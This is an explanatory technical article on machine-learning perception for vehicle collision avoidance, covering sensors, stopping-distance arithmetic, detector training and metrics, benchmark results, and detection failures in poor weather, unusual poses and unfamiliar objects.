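# Machine learning for collision avoidance in road vehicles and off-road machinery: methods, testing and failures

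## What a vehicle must do to avoid a collision

Collision avoidance means detecting a likely crash and braking or steering to prevent it or reduce its severity. For most of the history of motoring, drivers did this alone. Honda sold the first production car that could brake by itself in 2003, and automatic braking is now common in ordinary cars. Driverless taxis handle whole trips, and some tractors and mining trucks work without an operator in the cab. Many of these machines depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

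### From sensor to brake

To avoid a collision, a vehicle must sense, detect, track, predict, decide and act. When a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, an approaching car's sensors record light, radio echoes or laser reflections. A detector, a learned model that turns sensor data into a list or map of objects, marks one patch of the scene as a person and attaches a confidence score, such as 0.8 out of 1. A single image shows the person's position but not their motion, so tracking software links the same person across successive images and works out their speed and direction. Prediction software extends that track a few seconds ahead to estimate whether the pedestrian will continue into the lane or stop at its edge. Decision software compares the predicted path with the car's own and selects a response, such as slowing down, braking hard or steering around the pedestrian. The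 brakes and steering carry out the response, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

*A comprehensive review of machine learning approaches for decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (Maidin, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) groups the steps differently, into three layers: perception, decision-making and motion control. Under any grouping, errors in early steps affect later ones, so if the detector misses the pedestrian, no later step can brake for that pedestrian.

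Collision avoidance relies mainly on three kinds of sensor, one of which is the camera. A camera records color and texture, so software can use its images to tell a cyclist from a post or to read a sign. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from an object's apparent size, position in the image or movement. *Survey of Autonomous Vehicles’ Collision Avoidance Algorithms* (Hamidaoui, Talhaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that cameras are cheap and accurate in good light, but weak at night, in bad weather and when something blocks the view.

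Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. It measures closing speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency, whereas a camera can only infer it. Hamidaoui and colleagues rate radar the best of the three in rain, snow, fog and darkness. Its resolution is coarse, though, so an echo carries little information about shape, and a flat piece of metal on the road can return a strong echo.

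Lidar times laser pulses in the same way and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points that gives precise distances and recognizable shapes. It costs more, generates a lot of data to process, and works less well in bad weather.

Most driverless vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate of the surroundings. Hamidaoui and colleagues conclude that fusion makes detection more reliable but adds complexity and requires more computing power. Some conditions still degrade two sensors at once, as thick fog does with cameras and lidar. Fusion software also needs a way to settle disagreements, for instance when the camera data suggest a person is ahead but the radar data suggest the road is empty.

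### Time and distance

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A car traveling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a stationary truck, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the truck is moving at 5 m/s in the same direction, the closing speed falls to 10 m/s and the time rises to 3 seconds. The measure assumes that neither vehicle changes speed.

Stopping distance is the other half of the calculation:

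d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the vehicle's initial speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the vehicle travels during the delay. The second is the distance it travels while braking, because a vehicle that brakes steadily takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed.

A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its braking and the delay before it brakes. The figures here assume a delay of 0.5 seconds for sensing, computing and building up brake pressure, then a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the car travels 10 m during the delay and 29 m while braking, about 39 m in all. At 90 mph (40.2 m/s), it travels 20 m and then 116 m, about 136 m in all. Dividing these distances by speed shows that the system must recognize a stationary hazard at least 1.9 seconds before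 impact at 45 mph and 3.4 seconds before impact at 90 mph. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. From September 2029, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* will require most manufacturers to fit new US cars with AEB that works at up to roughly 45 mph for pedestrians and 90 mph for vehicles ahead.

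If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 45 mph grows from 39 m to 61 m. An extra second of delay adds 20 m at the same speed, so warning the driver achieves less than braking automatically. The US track tests allow one second between the warning and the driver pressing the brake pedal.

Braking too late to avoid a collision still reduces the impact speed. If the system in a car traveling at 45 mph recognizes the hazard at 30 m, 9 m less than the car needs to stop, the car hits at about 25 mph, assuming the same delay and deceleration. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at that speed than at 45 mph.

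Steering around an obstacle by moving a car 2 m sideways takes about one second at any speed, at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². With the half-second delay, the car travels for 1.5 seconds, or 60 m at 90 mph, which is less than half the distance it needs to stop. Below roughly 31 mph, braking takes less room than steering. This comparison favors steering because it leaves out the need to straighten up again and assumes the adjacent lane is empty. If that lane is occupied, swerving can cause a worse crash than the one ahead.

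### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real hazard that the system does not detect or act on. A false alarm is a warning or braking event with no real hazard. The detector outputs a score, and designers choose the threshold at which the vehicle responds, so they can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The car in the earlier example ignores the pedestrian who scored 0.8 if the threshold is 0.9, but if the threshold is 0.3 it brakes for that pedestrian and also for many shadows and roadside signs.

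Even a detector that is rarely wrong can make a car brake unnecessarily too often, because it processes so many images. Suppose it processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly reports a person in the lane in one image out of a million. If the car brakes on every such report, it brakes for nothing about once in 28 hours of driving. Few owners would tolerate this, and a following car could hit it from behind. Braking only when the same object appears in several consecutive images prevents some of these errors, but waiting for three more images takes 0.3 seconds, which adds 6 m to the stopping distance at 45 mph. Some errors would remain, since whatever caused the mistake in one image is often still there in the next.

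Better sensors and detectors allow fewer misses for the same number of false alarms. The US standard requires cars to stop in time and also tests for false braking. One test involves driving over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. In the false-braking tests, the system may not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce. The discussion of AEB covers how manufacturers set braking thresholds.

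### Who is driving

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on whether a person is there to catch what the system misses. Engineers and regulators describe the person's role using six levels of driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table follows the plain-language versions in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

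| Level | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, one at a time | Drives and stays fully engaged |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together, in some conditions | Stays fully engaged throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, with no one ready to take over | Rides as a passenger |
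| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the automation steers or brakes while a human must supervise and remains responsible. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, whose hardware and software do all the driving within set conditions with no human supervising from the seat. Waymo's driverless taxis are a familiar example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from them to explain what Level 5 would add.

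An automation level applies to whichever function is switched on, so the same car may run at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a Level 0 car may have excellent AEB.

The levels also assign roles without measuring performance. A driver who looks at a phone while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver, and the system's designers are counting on that person to notice anything the system misses. By the arithmetic above, the driver has two or three seconds to do so. According to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the SAE text, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the human to take over. That is enough time for a handover at the end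 of a traffic jam or when a sensor is failing, but not when a pedestrian appears 40 m ahead, so a Level 3 system has to avoid sudden collisions by itself, as a Level 4 system does.

### The conditions a system is built for

Every level except the fifth has limits. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. One example in the SAE text is a Level 3 feature that drives in dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway. Once the traffic clears, the car has left the domain and the human must drive. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver. The draft text called for manufacturers to describe the domain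 in some detail, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

The SAE levels cover only public roads, and a field has no lanes or speed limits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for describing the conditions in which farm machinery is designed to operate. For a driverless tractor, these might be a single mapped and fenced field, daylight, and limits on crop height, slope and dust.

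A written description of this kind does not guarantee that the learned parts work throughout the domain, because the conditions a model meets in use may differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Maidin and colleagues cite a study that retrained YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on images from Quebec roads in varied weather. Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, rose by 29.1%, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, rose by 33%. These gains suggest that the earlier training images did not represent those roads well. Part of the improvement may reflect a closer match between the training and test images in camera and labeling, and the retrained detector's average precision was still only 0.475 out of 1.

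On a farm, a detector might be trained on people standing upright in short spring crops. In late summer, the same field could hold a worker crouching among tall maize, coated in dust and half hidden by leaves. If the design domain doesn't specify crop height, the tractor is still operating within its stated limits. Because traffic situations vary endlessly and the domain itself can change over time (*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, 2024), no training set covers every case.

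### Written rules and learned parts

Distribution shift matters more as more of the chain relies on machine learning. Detection changed first, with neural networks trained on labeled images largely replacing programs that engineers wrote to look for particular edges and outlines. Tracking still relies heavily on the Kalman filter, a formula from 1960 that blends the last estimate of an object's position with the newest measurement according to how uncertain each one is. Prediction began with simple assumptions, such as that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed, and now often uses models trained on recorded traffic.

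Decision-making has advanced more slowly. Maidin and colleagues describe most decision modules as rule-based, and consider them inflexible and computationally demanding in real traffic. Planning software has traditionally searched a map for a clear path with methods such as A*, which Hamidaoui and colleagues find effective where the map and obstacles are known in advance but poor where things move unpredictably. Researchers have responded by developing planners that learn by trial and error, and some companies now train a single network to produce a driving path from sensor data. The last step, turning a braking command into pressure at the wheels, still relies mostly on conventional control engineering.

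## How learned detectors find people and objects

A detector works on one frame at a time, either a single camera image or one full sweep of the lidar. For each object, it reports a class such as "pedestrian", a box and a confidence score. Most detectors follow the same few steps for either sensor.

### From a frame to a list of objects

A camera image of the pedestrian stepping out from between two parked vans reaches the detector as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers. The largest part of the network, the backbone, turns these numbers into features. In a convolutional backbone, small filters slide across the image and produce a high value wherever the pixels match a certain pattern. Early filters match edges, and later ones match combinations of edges that often make up a leg or a wheel. By the last layer, an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels may have shrunk to a map of 100 by 56 cells.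 Each cell holds several hundred numbers that describe one patch of the scene and its surroundings.

The next layers turn cells into candidate objects. For each cell and class, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the cell is to contain the center of an object of that class. The cell at the middle of the pedestrian might score 0.8 for "pedestrian", 0.1 for "cyclist" and almost 0 for "car". Another set of outputs, the box regression, gives the size of the box and the exact position of its center. A 3D detector predicts seven numbers per box: three for position, three for size and one for heading.

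Neighboring cells cover almost the same part of the scene, so one person usually produces several boxes. To remove the duplicates, software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next-highest. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Removing duplicates this way can also delete the box around a real person, such as a child walking close beside a parent. Some newer detectors do not need this step, because their training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction and counts any extra prediction as an error.

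Finally, the software drops every box that scores below the confidence threshold.

### Training on labeled frames

Engineers train the network on recorded frames in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. For each frame they calculate a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is:

L = L_class + λ·L_box

At a cell that contains a pedestrian, L_class is −ln p, where p is the score for "pedestrian". A score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. At a cell with no pedestrian, L_class is −ln(1 − p), which grows as the score rises. L_box adds up the differences between the predicted and labeled position and size, and applies only where there is a real object. The constant λ sets the weight of box errors relative to class errors. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the loss,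 makes those changes and moves on to more frames.

Most cells contain no person or object to detect. If only three of 5,600 cells contain pedestrians, the many small losses from background cells can add up to more than the losses from those three. Many detectors therefore use focal loss, which commonly multiplies each class loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the network gave to the right answer. A background cell with q = 0.99 then has its class loss divided by 10,000.

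Drawing boxes by hand in three dimensions is slow and expensive, so companies increasingly let one model label data for another. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Waymo trained detectors on 50 million driving examples, with most labels supplied by a slower model that could use later frames as well as earlier ones. A mid-sized version trained only on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public benchmark, scored 66.8 out of 100. Training first on the 50 million examples raised the score to 71.5, and a further round on 600,000 human-labeled segments raised it to 75.7. The gains shrank as the data grew, which the researchers attribute partly to errors in the automatic labels and partly to driving being repetitive.

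### Misses, false alarms and average precision

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the labels on frames it did not train on. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a box must have the right class and an IoU of at least 0.7 for vehicles or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026). A given position error lowers IoU more for small objects. Seen from above, a box 25 cm to one side of a pedestrian 0.7 m square has an IoU of 0.47, which is below the threshold, while the same error along the length of a 4.5 m by 2 m car gives 0.89.

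Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The table shows results for an invented detector on frames that contain ten pedestrians, assuming the car brakes for every box above the threshold.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
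| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 21 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds one more pedestrian but adds four false alarms. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 adds fifteen more false alarms and finds no more pedestrians, because the network produced no usable box for the tenth pedestrian.

Average precision (AP) summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. *WinMamba* (2025) defines it as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here, multiplying each row's precision by the recall that row adds, then summing the results, gives roughly 0.79. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

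A car has to run at one threshold, though, and AP can rise while the output becomes less useful for braking. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) lowered their detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 on nuScenes, a benchmark recorded in Boston and Singapore. The number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291, and mAP rose by 0.031. The test frames contain only 121,861 objects that count in the scoring, so more than half of the boxes at the lower threshold must be wrong. These boxes lower AP very little because they are at the bottom of the ranking.

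Scoring on nuScenes uses the distance between centers instead of overlap. A box is correct if its center lies within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m of the real one, and mAP averages the four results. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with average errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked:

NDS = (1/10) · [5·mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))]

CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, has an mAP of 0.596, and its five errors add up to 1.302. Its NDS is therefore (5 × 0.596 + 5 − 1.302)/10, or 0.668.

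The nuScenes scoring rules fit city driving better than highway braking. The 4 m tolerance is wider than a typical lane, so a box on the sidewalk can count as a correct detection of someone in the road. Scoring stops at 50 m for vehicles and 40 m for pedestrians, but a car at 90 mph needs about 136 m to stop. A high nuScenes score therefore doesn't show that a detector can find a stopped truck in time at highway speed.

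### Finding objects in lidar and radar data

A lidar frame is a list of points in space, but image filters need a regular grid. Most lidar detectors therefore first divide the space around the vehicle into small blocks called voxels and summarize the points in each one. The network then processes only the voxels that contain points, flattens the result into a map seen from above, and predicts object centers and boxes on that map, much as a camera detector does on an image.

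Lidar data thin out quickly with distance. The 32-beam lidar on the nuScenes cars has beams about 1.3 degrees apart, so at 40 m they are roughly 0.9 m apart and about two cross a standing adult. Lidar detectors commonly merge several sweeps to get more points. Waymo's benchmark has a separate difficulty level, Level 2, that includes objects with as few as one lidar point.

Radar detectors work in a similar way on maps of echo strength by distance and angle. Radar's resolution is coarse, and Khatab, Fathy and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Fusion and Perception for Autonomous Driving*, also list false detections from waves that bounce off more than one surface among its weaknesses. Newer imaging radars also measure height, which helps distinguish a bridge from a truck beneath it.

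A camera detector has to infer distance. An adult 1.75 m tall at 40 m and a teenager 1.55 m tall at 35.4 m appear the same height in the image, so a network that mistakes one for the other misplaces the person by 4.6 m. Using shadows, the point where the feet meet the road and movement between frames reduces the error, but the error still tends to grow with distance.

### Combining sensors

Fusion can happen before, during or after detection. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed sensor data. For example, software might project each lidar point into the camera image and attach the image network's guess for that pixel, so that the point has a label such as "probably a person" as well as a position. This method loses camera information wherever the lidar has no points. The matching is also fragile. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual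 Alignment and Generative Captions* that a small calibration error or a pole in front of a car can give a point the wrong label.

Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then compares the lists of detections. Deniz and Koçyiğit tested a very simple version that uses camera detections to check CenterPoint's lidar boxes. A box keeps its score if a camera detection of the same class overlaps it. The rule multiplies the score by 0.85 if all the overlapping detections are of other classes, and by 0.6 if there are none. This raised mAP from 0.596 to 0.630 without any training. The rule can only lower scores, so it can't recover a pedestrian the lidar detector missed. It can also cause a miss. If the threshold is 0.4 and glare prevents the camera from detecting a real person, a lidar score of 0.6 drops to 0.36 and the person is missed.

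Many current systems combine features from different sensors inside the network, on a shared bird's-eye-view map. Each cell of this map stores every sensor's features for one patch of ground around the vehicle. Lidar and radar data already include distance, so they fit onto the map easily. For each patch of a camera image, the network estimates the probability of each of many distances and spreads the patch's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. In STELLAR, the network joins the lidar, radar and camera features cell by cell, and a single backbone processes the result. Weak traces of a pedestrian in two sensors can then add up to a confident detection. Late fusion may miss the pedestrian if each sensor's detector has already discarded its trace.

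A network trained on working sensors may do badly when one fails. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a design that keeps a camera branch, a lidar branch and a fused branch, and chooses among them according to the scene. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes another compromise, MV2DFusion, in which each sensor's own detector proposes candidate objects and a shared network then exchanges information between the two sets.

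### Occupancy networks

Bounding boxes suit cars and people, but they are a poor fit for a fallen tree or a ladder sticking out of a van. A detector also cannot report a class it was not trained on. An occupancy network divides the space around the vehicle into voxels and predicts whether each is filled, so the car can avoid a mattress on the road even if the network has no "mattress" class. Training uses the same kind of class loss, with one term per voxel, and the labels often come from lidar points accumulated over many frames.

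Dividing an area 100 m square and 6 m high into 20 cm voxels gives 7.5 million cells, far more output than a few dozen boxes. A filled voxel alone also doesn't show the planner whether a parked car or a person about to walk is ahead. Many systems therefore predict both boxes and occupancy. STELLAR's occupancy output also gives each voxel a class, and training on occupancy as well as boxes and road layout raised the mid-sized detector's score slightly, from 76.3 to 76.6.

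### Open-vocabulary detectors

Another way to avoid a fixed list of classes is to define classes with words. A vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of captioned images, turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a photo of an excavator and the word "excavator" have similar embeddings. An open-vocabulary detector predicts an embedding for each object, and software assigns the object the phrase with the closest embedding. Engineers supply the phrases, so they can add a class by typing a new one.

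At Waymo, Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model to train a lidar detector. Their software removed the ground from each lidar sweep and grouped the remaining points into clusters without using labels. It then projected each cluster into the camera images, where the vision-language model produced an embedding and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short captions. The lidar network learned to reproduce the image and caption embeddings, so it needs no cameras in use. On the Waymo Open Dataset, its average precision was 42.3 for cyclists, compared with 7.5 for an earlier open-vocabulary method, but slightly lower for vehicles, at 59.3 compared with 62.4. The test counted detections as correct at an overlap (IoU) of only 0.4, so these figures aren't comparable with scores under the standard rules.

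Deniz and Koçyiğit did no training. They gave thirteen prompts to SAM3, a model that outlines everything in an image that matches a phrase, and used lidar points to place the results in space. This method found and correctly named 84% of objects in range. The prompt "person" also picked out people on billboards, and changing it to "pedestrian" corrected this. Computing time grows with the number of prompts, and objects that match none of them are still a problem, so open-vocabulary detection complements occupancy methods more than it replaces them.

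### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives recent nuScenes results on a scale of 0 to 100. *GaussianFusion* (2026) scored 3.2 mAP points higher than BEVFusion, an influential 2023 design based on the shared map. *CAM3DNet* (2026) uses only cameras. Its results come from the official test frames and GaussianFusion's from the validation frames, so the gap between the two models' scores is approximate.

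| System | Sensors in use | Human labels in training | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GaussianFusion* | Cameras and lidar | Boxes and classes | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| *CAM3DNet* | Cameras | Boxes and classes | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Lidar | Boxes only | 36.9 | 40.3 |
| Deniz and Koçyiğit | Cameras and lidar | None from nuScenes | 29.8 | 34.8 |
| Deniz and Koçyiğit | Cameras | None from nuScenes | 18.3 | 28.2 |

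Detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset are ranked by average precision on Level 2 objects, weighted by how accurately they predict heading. The largest STELLAR model, with 483 million parameters, scored 81.8 on the test frames. The previous best, a 2025 system called MAD, scored 80.2 using 99 earlier frames, while STELLAR used three.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla is the best-known carmaker that relies only on cameras. It removed radar and ultrasonic sensors from its cars to cut costs and simplify production, according to ArenaEV. Supporters also argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are well suited to reading signs and lane markings, and that using one kind of sensor avoids conflicting readings from two. Cheap sensors can go on every car sold, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, notes that Tesla trains its software on data from customers'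 cars.

Waymo (2026) argues, based on more than 200 million miles of driving, that safe driverless operation at scale needs cameras, lidar and radar together. Its sixth-generation vehicles carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, which Waymo (2024) presented as cheaper than the previous set. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the standards Waymo wants would favor its own head start. Its mileage is good evidence that several sensors can work, but weaker evidence that cameras alone can't, because Waymo has not run a camera-only fleet for comparison.

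The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because they use identical camera detections and differ only in the source of distance. Measured distance adds 11.5 points. Benchmarks favor lidar, since nuScenes leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, and a camera gets no credit for finding one. An error of a few meters also matters less for braking than missing an object completely, because a car at 45 mph covers 4.6 m in under a quarter of a second.

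Extra sensors help most with complete misses. If cameras missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and lidar independently missed one in 1,000, both would miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. The real benefit is smaller because failures are not independent. A parked van, for instance, can hide a child from every sensor on the car. The benefit matters more in a driverless taxi than in a car whose driver is watching the road.

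### Rare classes behind the average

The standard nuScenes score counts adults, children and construction workers as one "pedestrian" class and omits some other classes, such as strollers. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from the self-driving company Waabi, reports separate scores for all 18 labeled classes. Its detector combines lidar and cameras with two large pretrained image models. The detector's mean average precision was 54.6 overall, 79.9 on the common classes and 27.6 on the rarest. Its average precision was 90.7 for adults, 40.1 for strollers and 29.8 for children, while the two earlier methods compared in detail scored under 9 for children.

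A detector can score low on children without missing most of them, because labeling a child as an adult also counts as an error. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a lidar-only model finds a child but makes this mistake. A car would brake just the same, but the label matters more for predicting what the child will do next.

Adding cameras to lidar improves detection of rare classes far more than common ones. Giving a lidar detector image features raised mAP from 76.3 to 80.1 on common classes and from 10.6 to 24.7 on the rarest. On Waymo's three broad classes, adding cameras to lidar raised the mid-sized STELLAR model's score by only 0.8 points, so an average over broad classes understates what cameras add. The Waabi detector is too slow to run in a moving car, and its developers suggest using it to label training data for faster models.

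Average scores also don't reflect when misses happen. Missing one pedestrian for ten consecutive frames lowers the score about as much as missing ten pedestrians for one frame each, but at ten frames a second, only the repeated miss delays braking by a full second.

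## Why detectors miss people and objects in unfamiliar conditions

When a detector misses something for many frames, the cause usually lasts as long as the miss, such as darkness, mud on a lens or a pose that was rare in the training images. Often every component is working as its makers intended. Engineers call this problem the safety of the intended functionality, and the international standard ISO 21448 covers it. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the limits of a function or its implementation, rather than to conventional concerns such as a failed part.

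Detectors miss people and objects for physical reasons, when less information reaches the sensor, and for statistical reasons, when the network handles the information badly because the scene differs from its training data. A rough way to tell them apart is to show the recorded frame to a person. If the person can find a pedestrian that the detector missed, the cause is probably statistical. Many misses at night have both causes, since the image is dark and most training images show clear days.

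### Light, weather and dirt

A camera pixel counts photons, and the random variation in that count grows only with its square root, so images taken in less light are noisier. If a black coat reflects 5% of the light that falls on it and a white shirt reflects 80%, the coat reflects a sixteenth as much light and its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as high. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Low-beam headlights point downward to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they may light only a distant pedestrian's legs.

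Glare from a low sun or an oncoming headlight drives pixels to their maximum value, so everything in that part of the image turns the same white. Light that scatters inside the lens also spreads a haze over the surrounding pixels. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's supervised driving software, a driver-assistance system, over crashes in glare, fog and dust.

In fog, droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and add a gray veil, so contrast falls with distance:

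C = C₀ · e^(−3d/V)

In fog, the contrast of an object at distance d is C = C₀ · 0.05^(d/V), where C₀ is its contrast close up and V is the visibility, the distance at which contrast drops to 5% of C₀. When visibility is 100 m, a person 20 m away keeps 55% of their contrast and a person 50 m away keeps 22%. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo from 50 m has roughly 5% of its clear-air strength, and droplets near the sensor also return echoes.

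Raindrops on a lens or windshield distort and blur the image, and wet asphalt reflects headlights. Snow covers curbs and lane markings, and falling flakes reflect lidar pulses. Mud or ice on a lens blocks the same part of every frame, so waiting for several frames before deciding doesn't help. Dust and crops cause similar problems for tractors and mining trucks.

### How much accuracy falls

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a US driving dataset. They then tested them, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. The table gives each detector's mean average precision on clear days, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the percentage by which it fell in each condition.

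| Detector | Clear-day mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The loss at night is smaller for cars and people, the most common road users, than the average across all classes. Mean average precision gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, but the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. For YOLO11m, average precision fell by 91% for trucks and 78% for buses, but by 35% for people and 22% for cars. Mean average precision over cars and people alone fell by 27%.

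Even so, the remaining loss consists mostly of misses. YOLO11m found 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" boxes that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Its confidence scores also stayed accurate. Mahin and colleagues found that calibration error, the average gap between a detector's scores and the share of its boxes that are correct, stayed below 0.03 for all three YOLO models in every condition. This measure covers only the boxes a detector reports, so a detector can miss almost two-thirds of pedestrians and still be well calibrated.

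Fog still reduced average precision for people by 9% to 13%, and this may understate its effect because labelers may have left out anyone the fog hid completely. The two datasets also differ in cameras and streets, so the drops don't measure the effect of weather alone. Carmakers can train on images of night and rain, which these experiments deliberately left out.

Corrupted-image benchmarks add computer-generated fog, blur or noise to clear images, so the scene stays the same. Mahin and colleagues report that Michaelis and colleagues found large drops in detection performance on one of these, the Robust Detection Benchmark. However, simulated effects such as snow are only as realistic as the formulas used to generate them.

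### Poses, hidden legs and new places

A person in clear view can also be hard to detect. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The researchers used the labeled positions of 17 body points, such as ankles and elbows, to sort people by pose and by which parts were hidden.

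| Group with more misses | Compared with | Extra misses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | Same point visible | 21.1 |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | Same point visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
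| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |

Several of these groups matter for braking. A parked van hides the legs of someone stepping out from behind its hood, a person waiting at a curb often stands with legs together, and a person crossing the road is seen from the side. The figures for hidden body points overlap because someone with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee too.

Rarity doesn't explain every gap in detection. Straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones in these images, yet detectors missed people with straight elbows more often. People seen from behind were the least common of the three orientation groups and the easiest to detect. A narrow outline with few distinctive edges may be harder to tell from a post.

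New regions differ in their objects as well as their backgrounds. In 2017 Volvo reported that kangaroos confused its animal detection system in Australia. The system judged distance partly from where an animal met the ground, so it overestimated the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop. The detector described earlier, which improved after retraining on Quebec roads, had a milder form of the same problem.

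### Objects that have no class

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates anomalies, which are unusual members of a known class (such as an odd-looking truck), from objects of an unknown class, which may include lost cargo.

Ordinary training can make unknown objects harder to detect. Suppose a mattress lies on the road in a training image and "mattress" is not among the classes. The cells it covers count as background, so the loss −ln(1 − p) pushes every class score p there toward zero. The network learns to give mattresses low scores.

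An unknown object can also receive a high score for the wrong class. Many networks that label every pixel convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a strange object gets a raw score of 2 for "car" and −3 for both "person" and "road", the probability of "car" is 99%, even if real cars usually get a raw score of 10. The calculation only compares the known classes with one another, so it cannot show that none of them fits. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes conventional detectors as either ignoring unknown objects or misclassifying them with overconfident scores.

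Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this weakness because datasets such as nuScenes have a fixed set of classes, as *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on unlabeled hazards, points out. Researchers have built special tests instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five of them, three with unfamiliar things such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two with small obstacles such as boxes and debris. One score is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects.

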